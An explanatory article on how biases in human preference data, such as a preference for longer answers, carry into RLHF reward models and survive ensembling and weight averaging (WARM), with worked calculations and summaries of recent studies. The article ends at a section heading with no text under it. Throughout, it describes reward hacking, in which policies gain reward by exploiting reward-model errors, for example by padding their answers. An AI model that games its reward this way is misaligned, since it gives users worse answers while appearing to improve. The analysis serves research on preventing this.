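# Biases in human preference data that survive the averaging of reward models

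## How do human preferences become a reward, and what is a spurious correlation?

Developers of chat assistants train them partly on human judgements. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and the developers fit a model that predicts those picks. They call it a reward model because its predictions serve as the reward when they train the assistant further. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters' picks reflect their habits as well as their good judgement, and a reward model fitted to those picks reproduces both. Training several reward models and averaging them removes many errors, but a habit found throughout their shared training data tends to remain.

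Suppose someone asks an assistant what twelve pencils cost if a shop sells three for $2. One answer reads: "Twelve pencils are four sets of three, so they cost $8." The other also gives $8 but restates the question, explains what a unit price is, works the sum twice and ends with a tip about buying in bulk. None of the extra text helps the person who asked, but a rater with a long queue of such pairs picks the second answer because it looks more thorough. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) produced pairs like this on purpose in *One Bias After Another* by prompting a language model to pad correct answers to school maths problems. The answers grew from an average of 171 words to 477, while the solutions stayed the same.

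### From picks to a score

Preference data consist of many such records, each with a prompt, two answers, and a label for the answer the rater preferred. Raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of human comparisons, were asked to grade their preference (slightly better, better, much better) and explain it in 10 to 50 words. They could also mark both answers as too bad to rank. Some labels don't come from hired raters. One dataset in *A Long Way to Go* (2023), by Singhal, Xu and colleagues, takes answers from the question site Stack Exchange and treats the one with more upvotes as the preferred one. The standard training method uses only the winner of each pair and discards the grade and the written reason, so a note such as "more thorough", which might have alerted someone to the padding, never reaches the reward model.

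The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score r. To connect scores with picks, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid turns any difference in scores into a probability, and a difference of zero gives 0.5. If the reward model gives the padded pencil answer 1.5 and the short one 0.5, the difference is 1. Sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 raters in 100 will pick the padded answer. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded picks as probable as possible, in practice by minimising the negative logarithm of each pick's probability. If the rater picked the padded answer, this loss is 0.31. If the rater picked the short one, it is 1.31, and the training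 step narrows the gap between the scores. The prediction depends only on the difference, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change it, and a score has meaning only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

### From a score to a policy

Developers then use the reward model to score answers that no rater has seen. These answers come from the policy, the language model they want to improve or steer. The simplest method, best-of-N, draws N answers from the policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. It requires no training, but the policy must generate N answers for each one the user sees.

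The alternative is to train the policy on the reward. The objective to maximise is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_start)

Here x is a prompt, y an answer that the policy π gives to it, and E the average over both. The second term is the KL penalty. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, π_start. It is zero if nothing has changed, and the number β sets the price of moving. (Best-of-N also moves away from the starting model, but only so far: for N = 16 the divergence is at most about 1.8.) The policy that maximises this objective has a known form, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, take as their starting point:

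π*(y | x) ∝ π_start(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

If the starting model in the pencil example is equally likely to give either answer, then with scores of 1.5 and 0.5 and β = 0.5, the trained policy gives the padded answer e², or about 7.4, times as often as the short one. The predicted odds that a rater prefers the padded answer were only 2.7 to 1. The size of the gaps between scores therefore matters as well as their ranking, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

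The formula also shows the limits of the KL penalty. An undeserved point of reward has the same effect in the exponential as a deserved one. The penalty restricts how far the policy moves in total but does not correct the errors in r, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?*. When a policy gains reward through such errors without giving better answers, researchers call it reward hacking. *Helping or Herding?* reproduces a real case in which reward models trained on helpfulness data gave a positive score to a long-winded reply that did not respond to the user. Optimisation makes such cases more likely because the policy's answers drift away from those that raters compared, towards answers whose scores nobody has checked.

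### Noise and bias

Some labelling errors are accidental, as when a rater gets tired, misreads a sentence, or could go either way. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and chose the same side in 68.0% of them. The sample is small. If all pairs were equally hard, this is the rate one would expect from people who pick their own usual favourite 80% of the time. Raters also disagree with each other. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper on averaging reward models, cites 72.6% agreement between the labellers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

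Errors that follow no pattern are label noise, and they do limited harm. Suppose raters pick the better answer 80% of the time, and then a quarter of all labels flip at random, the share that Ramé and colleagues swapped in one of their experiments. The better answer now wins 65% of the time. A reward model fitted to many of these labels learns a reward gap of 0.62 between the better and worse answers, instead of 1.39. It still scores the better answer higher, and random flips favour neither long answers nor short ones.

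Suppose instead that raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The best-fitting reward model then scores the longer answer about 0.41 higher. Because this bias is systematic, ten times as many labels from the same raters would narrow the margin of error but leave the gap unchanged. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this result for a simplified form of direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They show that more data from the same source does not reduce dependence on the misleading feature.

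Agreement rates are of little help in finding bias. Two raters who both favor long answers agree with each other, so a dataset can be consistent and still strongly biased. The literature does not always separate bias from noise. Ramé and colleagues write, under the heading of label noise, that raters may rely on length, bullet points or politeness when a comparison is hard. This is plausible for tired raters, but a preference for bullet points pushes labels in the same direction, so it will not cancel out the way misclicks do.

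### What makes a feature spurious

A core feature is a property that makes an answer better, such as correctness. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data without making the answer better, like the padding in the pencil answer. Both definitions depend on who decides what makes an answer better.

Moya and colleagues, who call core features causal, assume that human preferences stay the same when an answer's spurious features change but its causal features do not. Read literally, this is false of the pencil rater, whose pick depended on the padding. They recognize that spurious features may well sway raters, but call them spurious because they should not determine what the policy does. The preferences in their assumption must then be something like those raters would have if they attended only to what matters.

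Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if, with the prompt and all other features held fixed, the expected true quality of an answer does not depend on it. Long answers to maths questions might be right more often than short ones, so length would predict quality, but it would still be spurious if longer answers were no better among right answers or among wrong ones. This definition refers to true quality rather than raters' judgments, and preference data does not record true quality. Unless someone also checks the answers, a rater who picks long answers because they tend to be right produces the same preference data as a rater who simply likes long answers.

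Length is the standard example of a spurious correlation, partly because it is easy to measure and partly because it has turned up in RLHF from the beginning. Singhal and colleagues found that the longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of pairs in a question-answering dataset with human labels, 59.6% of Stack Exchange pairs, and 63.1% of pairs in a set of machine-generated dialogues. These imbalances are modest, yet policies trained with a reward that measured only length nearly matched those trained with the learned reward model. On the question-answering data, the length-only policy beat its starting model 56% of the time, against 58% for the ordinary one. The judges were language models simulating human annotators, and they may favour length themselves, so both win rates are probably inflated. Even so, the learned reward did little better than length alone. The models were small and date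 from 2023, and some newer reward models penalise length instead.

People still prefer longer answers. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of answers to clinical cases, the preferred answers were systematically longer even when they were no safer. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models. It added separate coefficients for differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model. The coefficient for length was 0.249, while those for lists, headers and bold text were each about 0.03 or less. Controlling for all of these dropped GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th.

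Whether the 6th or the 11th place is right depends on whether length ought to count, and LMSYS concedes that what to treat as a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation". Its own example is a worked explanation, which makes an answer both longer and better. Law is a harder case because a good legal answer needs space to deal with exceptions and edge cases. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators compared legal answers of deliberately different quality. Some later judged 300 pairs in which the weaker answer had been replaced with a new version that reversed which of the two was longer. About 66% of the better answers' advantage above chance was associated with length. That estimate assumes that being longer helps a good answer as much as being shorter hurts it, and it doesn't measure how much of the extra length was substance. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model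 in RLHF* (2025) presents a method for removing length bias, but leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length, since people often rate fuller answers higher and sometimes ask for them. In the evidence that Lamparth and colleagues collect, reward scores rise with length when the added words carry information, and the curve flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens (words or parts of words).

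Calling length spurious involves a decision about what should count, and reasonable people decide differently. Fein and colleagues allow length to correlate with reward overall, but want it to make no difference once correctness is fixed. By that standard, any higher reward for the padded pencil answer is a bias. The annotators for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) put correctness first and could use length, fluency, politeness and formatting only to break ties. Under this rule, a rater may call the pencil pair a tie or choose by length. The rule is sensible for a person making one comparison at a time, but labels made this way could still mislead a reward model. The model has to put everything into a single score, so a preference for length learned from ties can carry over to pairs in which the longer answer is wrong.

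### Why not average several?

One remedy for an unreliable reward model is to train several and average them, since each makes some errors that the others do not. WARM (weight averaged reward models) does this by averaging the parameters of several reward models into one. Ramé and colleagues report large gains from it, but they acknowledge that it "does not completely eradicate all forms of spurious correlations or biases" in the preference data. In their example, if every reward model relies mainly on the length of a summary, the averaged model will probably rely on it too.

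## What does averaging reward models do, and what does it improve?

Developers average reward models in two ways. An ensemble scores each answer with several models and combines the scores. The other method, used by WARM, averages the models' parameters into a single model. Both methods help when the models make different errors, so much of the research is about how to get models that differ enough.

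### Combining the scores

To build an ensemble, developers usually copy one pretrained language model several times, give each copy a new final layer with random starting values, and train each copy on the same preference data in a different order. Each trained model then scores every answer, and a fixed rule combines the scores into one reward.

The mean is the simplest way to combine the models' scores, but one model that badly overrates an answer can pull it up. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) therefore tests two more cautious rules. The first takes the minimum score, so an answer earns an undeserved reward only if every model overrates it. The second subtracts a multiple of the variance between the scores from their mean, which lowers the reward wherever the models disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues subtract the standard deviation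 instead, and also try the median, which a single extreme score barely affects.

All of these rules except the mean need a common zero point. Suppose model A gives the padded pencil answer 1.5 and the short one 0.5, while model B gives them −0.3 and 0.3. The minimum is −0.3 for the padded answer and 0.3 for the short one, so the short one wins. Now add 10 to both of B's scores. B's predictions stay the same, since only differences count, but the minimum becomes 1.5 for the padded answer and 0.5 for the short one, and the padded answer wins. (Under the mean it leads by 0.2 in both cases.) Eisenstein and colleagues fix the zero point with a small extra term in the training loss:

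η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

Here y⁺ is the answer the rater preferred, y⁻ is the one the rater rejected, and η is a small number, 0.01 in the paper's experiments. The term is smallest when the two scores add up to zero, so it pulls A's scores towards 0.5 and −0.5 without changing the gap between them.

### How different are the models?

In an early test of ensembles, Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tried using disagreement between reward models to decide which pairs of summaries were worth sending to human raters. They hid the existing human labels on 92,858 pairs and used the ensemble to choose 4,096 to reveal. Choosing the pairs on which the models disagreed most worked no better than choosing at random.

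To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained another model on all the human labels, treated its predictions as the truth, and checked whether the ensemble disagreed most where it was most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was weak. It was 0.25 with three models and peaked at 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. Gleave and Irving suspected that the models were too similar because all of them started from the same pretrained language model, and suggested pretraining several language models instead.

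Coste and colleagues were much more optimistic a year later. In their experiments, a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stands in for human raters. It labels the pairs used to train five much smaller reward models, then scores the answers that the small models select or train a policy to give. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels. They tested best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 answers per prompt and never saw the gold score fall as N grew under the two cautious rules, the minimum and the variance penalty, though it did fall under the plain mean when labels were flipped. Ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules still needed a KL penalty, but a weight of 0.01 was enough, whereas a single reward model needed 0.2, which lowered quality. Four models gave most of the benefit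 of five.

These results are hard to apply to human preference data. The gold model both labels the data and judges the trained policy, so whatever it favours counts as quality. If it favours long answers, a policy that learns to pad its answers will seem to have improved. The only errors left for the ensemble to remove are the random label flips and the small models' failures to imitate the gold model.

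Eisenstein and colleagues studied three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that agree with their source. They used human labels for two of them. To follow up the suggestion about pretraining, they pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They changed only the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size. From each set of 25 they could build two kinds of five-model ensemble. The members of a finetune ensemble share a pretraining run, while those of a pretrain ensemble come from different runs.

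The 25 models were almost equally good on held-out pairs from the preference data. The largest ones predicted the raters' picks between Reddit summaries with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of these models each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they agreed only 40% of the time if they came from different pretraining runs and 57% if they came from the same one. Random picks would agree about 6% of the time.

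Each reward model also overrated the summaries it chose. When the large models chose the best of 64 summaries, they scored their choices 2.21 points above an average summary. Models with the same pretraining scored those summaries 1.96 points above average, and models with different pretraining scored them 1.68 points above. About a quarter of the apparent gain was therefore specific to the model that chose the summary, and a finetune ensemble would have detected less than half of that. In reinforcement learning, the disagreement between models grew as the policy moved away from its starting point, especially when the KL penalty was small. Accuracy on held-out pairs does not reveal either problem.

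### What the ensembles gained

The next table shows the best-of-N results for ensembles of the largest reward models. A chosen answer wins if an even larger reward model, T5-XXL, scores it above one from the starting policy. Answers chosen by a single reward model won on 85.3% of the Reddit posts and 77.9% of the dialogues.

| Rule | Reddit, finetune ensemble | Reddit, pretrain ensemble | Dialogue, finetune ensemble | Dialogue, pretrain ensemble |
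|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

The increase from 85.3% to 90.0% means the chosen summary fails to win on about a third fewer prompts. Models that differed only in their fine-tuning gave less than half of that improvement. The plain mean did best in all four columns, contrary to what Coste and colleagues' work would suggest. The cautious rules did slightly better on summaries only when the reward models were small.

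In reinforcement learning, the results depended heavily on the size of the reward models. With the largest ones and a very weak KL penalty (0.01), the summarising policy reached a T5-XXL score of 1.73 when trained on a single model and about 2.36 when trained on the mean of either kind of ensemble. With the smallest reward models and the same penalty, even the policy trained on the pretrain ensemble scored −0.82, compared with −0.34 when the penalty was three times as large. Averaging five poor reward models with different pretraining still produced a poor reward signal when the weak penalty let the policy move further from its starting point.

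T5-XXL, however, learned from the same preference data as the reward models, so it is not a neutral judge. If the raters tended to pick long summaries, T5-XXL and the reward models would all have learned to score long summaries higher. A policy that only pads its summaries would then win more often, and this shared bias would look like progress in the table. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the errors might be correlated, so they added a second evaluator, PaLM-2, a general-purpose language model that had not seen the preference data. They asked it which of two answers was better, sampled eight responses for each order of the answers, and took the majority verdict.

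PaLM-2's ratings confirmed that ensembles beat single models on both tasks. With best-of-N, PaLM-2 also rated the pretrain ensemble significantly higher than the alternatives on summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on dialogue. With reinforcement learning, PaLM-2 gave policies lower win rates as they moved further from the starting model, which revealed more reward hacking than T5-XXL's ratings had. An evaluator from outside the preference data is a better check, but it can't catch errors that it also makes, and PaLM-2 may well favour long answers too.

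### Averaging the weights

An ensemble of five models has to score every answer five times, which takes a lot of compute when a policy produces thousands of answers during training. Ramé and colleagues designed WARM to avoid this. They start from one language model that already follows instructions and train only a new final layer on the preference data, so that all the later runs start from the same reasonable parameters. They then fine-tune the whole model several times, with the data in different orders and with slightly different learning rates and dropout (the share of units that training switches off at random). Finally, they average each parameter across the runs. This produces a single reward model that takes no more compute to use than any one of the models they averaged.

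There is no obvious reason why this should work. The hidden units of a neural network can change places without changing what the network computes, so two networks may do the same job with their units in a different order, and the mean of their parameters would mix up units that have nothing to do with each other. Averaging works for models that share a pretraining because fine-tuning doesn't take them far apart. Researchers call the property linear mode connectivity. In the form that Ramé and colleagues use, it says that for any two such models φ₁ and φ₂, and any λ between 0 and 1,

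Acc((1 − λ)φ₁ + λφ₂) ≥ (1 − λ) · Acc(φ₁) + λ · Acc(φ₂)

where Acc is the share of preference pairs that a model ranks correctly. If one model is right on 76.0% of pairs and the other on 76.2%, the model halfway between them should be right on at least 76.1%. Ramé and colleagues tested this on 92,000 pairs of summaries from policies that the reward models had not met in training. It held, and the averaged model was about as accurate as an ensemble of the same two models.

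The property is an empirical regularity, and it can fail. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), averaging models from separate pretrainings produced a model that did little better than chance on standard benchmarks. Averaging can also fail when the models share an origin. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) averaged a reward model for images with the model from which it had been fine-tuned. The mixtures understood images less well than linear interpolation between the two models' scores would predict, and none predicted preferences better than the fine-tuned model alone. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some fine-tuned models interfere with the others and make a uniform average worse.

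So WARM gives up the kind of variety that helped Eisenstein and colleagues most. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and look for variety elsewhere, for example by starting the runs from different points in the instruction-following stage.

With WARM, a policy trained on the average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained on the best single one. The only task tested was summarising Reddit posts. PaLM-L, a larger language model prompted to act as a rater, supplied the preference labels and also judged the comparisons. As in the experiments with a gold model, any quirk in the rater's taste therefore counts as quality. The result shows that WARM satisfied this rater better under heavy optimisation, but not how human readers would have judged the summaries. The margin is still striking, because averaging two models had raised accuracy on unfamiliar summaries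 by less than one percentage point. Small gains in accuracy can matter a lot once optimisation starts to exploit the remaining errors.

The researchers also scored the policies with a larger, separately pretrained reward model. That score rose during training and then collapsed, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. Averaging more models delayed the collapse, though averaging ten gave no higher peak than averaging six. WARM also beat ordinary ensembles by this measure. The ensembles had only two members because larger ones needed too many computing resources to run, so the fair comparison is with a WARM model made from two reward models, which also scored higher.

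### The label-swapping test

Ramé and colleagues also claim that WARM is more robust to unreliable labels. To test this, they swapped the labels of 25% of the training pairs, trained two reward models, and compared their weight average with their ensemble. The weight average memorised fewer of the swapped labels. It was slightly worse on the correctly labelled training pairs, about as good or better on held-out pairs, and better on summaries from unfamiliar policies. They argue that each run memorises bad labels in its own way, and that averaging the weights weakens whatever only some of the runs have learned.

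Accuracy on unfamiliar summaries was about 76% with PaLM-L's original labels and about 71% after some labels were swapped. Averaging two models recovered less than one of the five lost percentage points.

Random swaps are also the easy case for averaging, because they are label noise. The test therefore supports a claim about careless raters but not about raters who share a bias, because their labels would train that bias into every run.

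### Averaging in recent work

Recent research on ensembles has largely aimed to reduce the computation they need. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes ensembles whose members share one language model and differ only in their final layer or in LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters trained while the rest stay fixed. The adapters worked better. *PIRA* (2025) describes ensembles as partly robust but includes them among methods that are "often complex and difficult to apply in practice". It instead uses a single model and averages its scores over several evaluation instructions. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) uses an ensemble of five as a baseline for a single model that estimates its own uncertainty.

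Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, move the averaging inside one model. They copy certain layers of a language model into eight parallel versions, called experts, and train the result on preference data. One expert processes every token, and a router picks a few of the other seven for each token. After training, they merge all eight into a single layer by a weighted average, giving the always-active expert a weight of 0.75. An ensemble of four reward models took about four hours to train and four times as long as a single model to score a batch of answers. UMM-RM took two hours to train and scored answers as fast as a single model.

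UMM-RM's advantage in quality over a plain ensemble is small. With GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, a policy trained on the best version of UMM-RM beat one trained on the ensemble mean in 22.0% of comparisons, lost in 17.6% and tied in the rest. A version that used fewer experts per token lost more often than it won. The reward models were also weak, so the result may not hold for stronger ones. The single baseline model picked the preferred answer in only 44.6% of helpfulness pairs, which is worse than chance. The larger model that Fu and Xue use to detect reward hacking learned from the same preference data, so it has the same problem as T5-XXL.

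Researchers now also average judges other than trained reward models. For policies that learn from their own judgements, *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) pools the answers of several policies and uses the answer with the most combined support as the reference, so that no policy depends only on its own confidence. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward for a maths solution is the average of how strongly four language models endorse it. The four came from different developers, which should make them more varied than any set of T5 models with different seeds. Their average was smoother than a single model's verdict, but it kept rising during long training while the share of correct solutions fell.

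Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, measured what averaging adds on maths problems with checkable answers. For each problem, ensembles of up to five judges chose among 32 attempts by a small language model. At least one attempt was correct in 44 of the 120 test problems. Choosing by the mean score of all five judges gave a correct attempt in 12 of those 44, compared with 9 for the best single judge and 13 for the minimum score. None of the five alternatives to the mean differed reliably from it. Moving from one judge to five clearly reduced how much the judges overrated the attempt they chose, but it raised the share of correct choices by only about 3 percentage points, with a confidence interval that almost reached zero. The generator was weak and the task narrow, so the exact numbers won't carry over to other settings. In a related experiment with panels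 of four judges, they estimated that the judges' errors overlapped so much that the four were worth about 1.5 independent ones.

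## Why does a bias that every model shares survive the average?

Averaging removes less error when the models' errors overlap, as those of Afrin and Shihab's judges do. A bias that every model shares sets a minimum error that adding more models can't reduce. Both results follow from a short calculation.

### The error of an average

Take the two pencil answers again. They are equally good, so the correct gap between their scores is zero. Suppose that reward models trained on the raters' picks tend to score the padded answer higher by an amount b. Each model also makes an error of its own, u, which is zero on average over repeated training runs and has variance s². Model i then gives a gap of b + uᵢ, and the mean of M models gives

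b + (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_M) / M

The expected square of this is b² plus the variance of the second part, because the cross term averages to zero. The variance of a mean is the sum of all M² covariances between the errors, divided by M². M of these covariances pair an error with itself and equal s². The other M(M − 1) pair the errors of two different models and equal ρs², where ρ is the correlation between them. Adding everything up gives

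expected squared error = b² + ρs² + (1 − ρ)s² / M

M appears only in the last term. With b = 0.3, s² = 0.16 and ρ = 0.25, the terms come to:

| Models | b² | ρs² | (1 − ρ)s² / M | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.024 | 0.154 |
| Unlimited | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.13 |

Averaging five models removes 38% of a single model's error, and adding any number of further models can reduce the error by only another 0.024. The shared bias makes up 36% of a single model's error and 69% of the error that remains as the number of models grows without limit.

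Averaging shrinks the typical error but makes the wrong ranking more frequent, because it removes the random errors that sometimes favoured the short answer. If the errors in this example follow a normal distribution, a single model scores the padded answer above the short one 77% of the time, the mean of five models does so 88% of the time, and the mean of infinitely many models 93%.

The calculation also shows why disagreement between models is a poor warning sign of a shared bias. The gaps of two models differ by uᵢ − uⱼ, which doesn't depend on b. The models in an ensemble therefore disagree by the same amount whether b is zero or large, so a rule that lowers the reward where models disagree does nothing to reduce the bias. This fits the weak link that Gleave and Irving found between disagreement and error.

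The term ρs² covers chance errors that all the models share, such as those from a quirk of their common pretraining or from a sample of labels in which long answers happened to do well. Separate pretraining lowers ρ, which is probably why Eisenstein and colleagues' pretrain ensembles did better. The four judges in Afrin and Shihab's panel were worth 1.5 independent judges, which would put ρ at about 0.56 if their errors were all the same size. Comparing the models within one ensemble can't distinguish a shared chance error from b, since both push every model the same way.

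### More labels from the same raters

Collecting new labels from the same raters would distinguish b from sampling error, since only b would stay the same. Moya and colleagues show where b comes from in a model simple enough to solve on paper.

In this model each answer has a fixed list of numbers, its features, some of them core and some spurious. The policy is log-linear, which means that the logarithm of an answer's probability is a weighted sum of its features, up to a constant for each prompt. For each recorded comparison, subtract the loser's features from the winner's and call the result Δφ. The theorem needs only two averages over the source of the data: μ, the mean of Δφ, and Σ, a table with the mean product of every two entries of Δφ. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises the average of

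−log sigmoid(β θ·Δφ)

where θ is the change in the weights since the start of training and β sets the price of moving, as in the KL penalty. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with βθ·φ as the score, so the result also describes a reward model that learns only its final layer on top of fixed features.

Each comparison pulls the weights in the direction of Δφ. The strength of the pull is proportional to 1 − sigmoid(βθ·Δφ), the probability that the model gives to the answer the rater turned down. As long as the margins βθ·Δφ are small, this is close to ½ − ¼βθ·Δφ. Training settles where the average pull is zero, which gives

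Σθ = (2/β)μ

Suppose there is one core feature, quality, and one spurious feature, length, with β = 1, μ = (0.04, 0.03) and Σ = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]. The equation becomes

θ_quality + 0.5 · θ_length = 0.08
0.5 · θ_quality + θ_length = 0.06

The solution is a weight of 0.067 on quality and 0.027 on length.

These numbers describe a dataset in which each difference counts as +1 if the winner has more of the feature and −1 if the loser does. The better answer wins 52% of comparisons, the longer answer wins 51.5%, and the better answer is also the longer one in 75% of pairs. The better answer wins 52.3% of comparisons when it is longer and 51% when it is shorter. The raters slightly favor longer answers, and the weight of 0.027 measures that preference.

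According to the theorem, a spurious weight arises from a mean difference in the spurious feature between winners and losers, or from a correlation between that feature and the core ones. Moya and colleagues add that this holds "generically", which allows exceptions. Suppose that the better answer wins 52% of the time whether or not it is longer. The longer answer then wins 51% of all comparisons because it is usually the better one. Here μ = (0.04, 0.02), and the weight on length is exactly zero. So length can correlate with both quality and winning and still get no weight. It gets weight if it helps predict which answer wins after the model has accounted for quality.

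That can happen even when raters ignore length. Suppose they do, but the model's quality feature points the wrong way in a random 10% of pairs. Then μ = (0.032, 0.02), the correlation in Σ drops from 0.5 to 0.4, and the weights are 0.057 on quality and 0.017 on length. Length gets weight because it carries some of the information about quality that the faulty feature has lost. Every reward model built on the same pretrained features would have the same fault and would put weight on length for the same reason.

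The weight can also be negative. If longer answers won exactly half the comparisons in the first example, so that μ = (0.04, 0), the weight on length would be −0.053. Longer answers are usually better in that dataset, so if they win no more often than shorter ones, raters must be marking them down for something.

The equation doesn't include the number of comparisons. More comparisons give better estimates of μ and Σ, so the weights converge to 0.067 and 0.027. Adding models doesn't help either. With fixed features the loss is convex and has a single lowest point, so runs that differ only in the order of the data end up with the same weights, and averaging them gives the same model. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the theorem, defines spurious energy as the mean square of the spurious part of the margin, which corresponds to b² averaged over all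 pairs. In the example it is 0.027², or about 0.0007, for any number of comparisons and models.

Moya and colleagues also bound how far a trained policy falls short of the best one after deployment. One part of the shortfall comes from the limited sample and shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as many labels roughly halve it. The rest comes from a change in the spurious features between training and deployment, and more labels from the same source don't reduce it. If length keeps predicting people's choices as it did in training, the weight on length does no harm. Training a policy on the reward can break that link, because the policy can add length without adding quality.

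The closed formula relies on strong assumptions. The features have to stay fixed, but fine-tuning a whole language model changes them. The margins also have to be small, as when raters pick the better answer 52% of the time, barely more often than chance. For raters who are right 80% of the time, the margin is 1.39, and the approximation gives a pull of 0.15, while the exact value is 0.20. In simulations with log-linear policies, the formula became inaccurate at larger margins, and a second-order correction brought it back in line with the simulated results.

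The general conclusion seems to hold more widely. Moya and colleagues trained a small neural network on pairs in which core and spurious features were correlated, and scrambled the features together so that the network had to separate them. When they reversed the correlation in the test pairs, the network picked the better answer only about 25% of the time. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs did not change that.

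They also fine-tuned a small language model to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, but irrelevant details such as lobby size and building age were correlated with the better hotel in the training data. The model chose correctly in 92% of pairs that resembled its training data. Its accuracy dropped to 74% when the correlation was removed and to 64% when it was reversed. The labels did not reflect any preference for large lobbies, so the model's reliance on such details came from the correlation. In both experiments the researchers introduced the correlation themselves, and it was probably stronger than most correlations in real preference data.

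### What weight averaging does to a shared feature

Averaging the weights of several models treats their common features differently from averaging their scores. Ramé and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy model and use it to explain why WARM memorizes swapped labels less. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the set-up to study classifiers on unfamiliar data.

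An input in the toy model consists of separate features, each of which predicts the right label in the training data. A training run learns feature j with probability pⱼ and otherwise misses it. The network has two layers, one that selects features and one that weights them. If a run misses a feature, both layers have a zero for it.

In a large ensemble, a share pⱼ of the runs have learned the feature and use it at full strength, while the rest don't use it, so the average score contains the feature with a coefficient of pⱼ. Weight averaging instead averages each layer separately. The selecting layer then lets the feature through at a strength of pⱼ, and the other layer multiplies it by pⱼ again, giving pⱼ². Ramé and colleagues expect the exponent to grow with depth, so that a network of L layers would keep a feature in proportion to pⱼᴸ.

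Suppose that every run learns length (p = 1), 70% learn quality and 20% learn some piece of noise, and that all three features are equally strong. Their shares of the reward are then:

| Feature | p | Share in an ensemble | Share after weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 | 53% | 65% |
| Quality | 0.7 | 37% | 32% |
| Noise | 0.2 | 11% | 3% |

Weight averaging nearly eliminates the noise, as Ramé and colleagues intend, but it also increases length's share of the reward and reduces quality's. The coefficient of length is 1 under both methods, but a policy's behavior depends on the shares, because a lower β makes up for any overall shrinking of the reward. These figures are for an unlimited number of runs. With six runs, as in WARM's main result, length would make up about 63% of the reward. With unlimited runs and three layers instead of two, it would make up 74%.

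All of this is a calculation in the toy model. Ramé and colleagues did not measure how often their runs learned length or quality, and the shift in shares is untested in real reward models. Quality would gain instead if every run learned it and only 70% learned length. The result depends on which features training finds most reliably. Moya and colleagues cite theoretical work in which gradient descent, the standard training procedure, fits easier features first. Counting words is easier than checking an argument, so I would guess from this theory that p is higher for length than for quality.

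Ramé and colleagues are more hopeful about the features that all runs share. They compare these features to causal mechanisms, which researchers look for by testing which relationships stay stable across environments. The comparison is weak because WARM's runs all learn from the same preference data, so a habit of the raters is at least as stable across runs as the effect of quality.

Lin and colleagues get the same result for two models by counting. A feature that both models learned has four times the weight of a feature that only one learned under weight averaging, and twice the weight in an ensemble. They use this to explain why weight averaging often beats ensembles on unfamiliar data, which makes sense if the shared features are core ones. But suppose each model has learned two core features and three spurious ones, and the models share all the spurious features and none of the core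 ones. Each model alone has three units of spurious weight against two of core weight. Their ensemble has six against four, which is the same ratio, and their weight average has twelve against four, which is much worse than either model alone.

### Models with different biases

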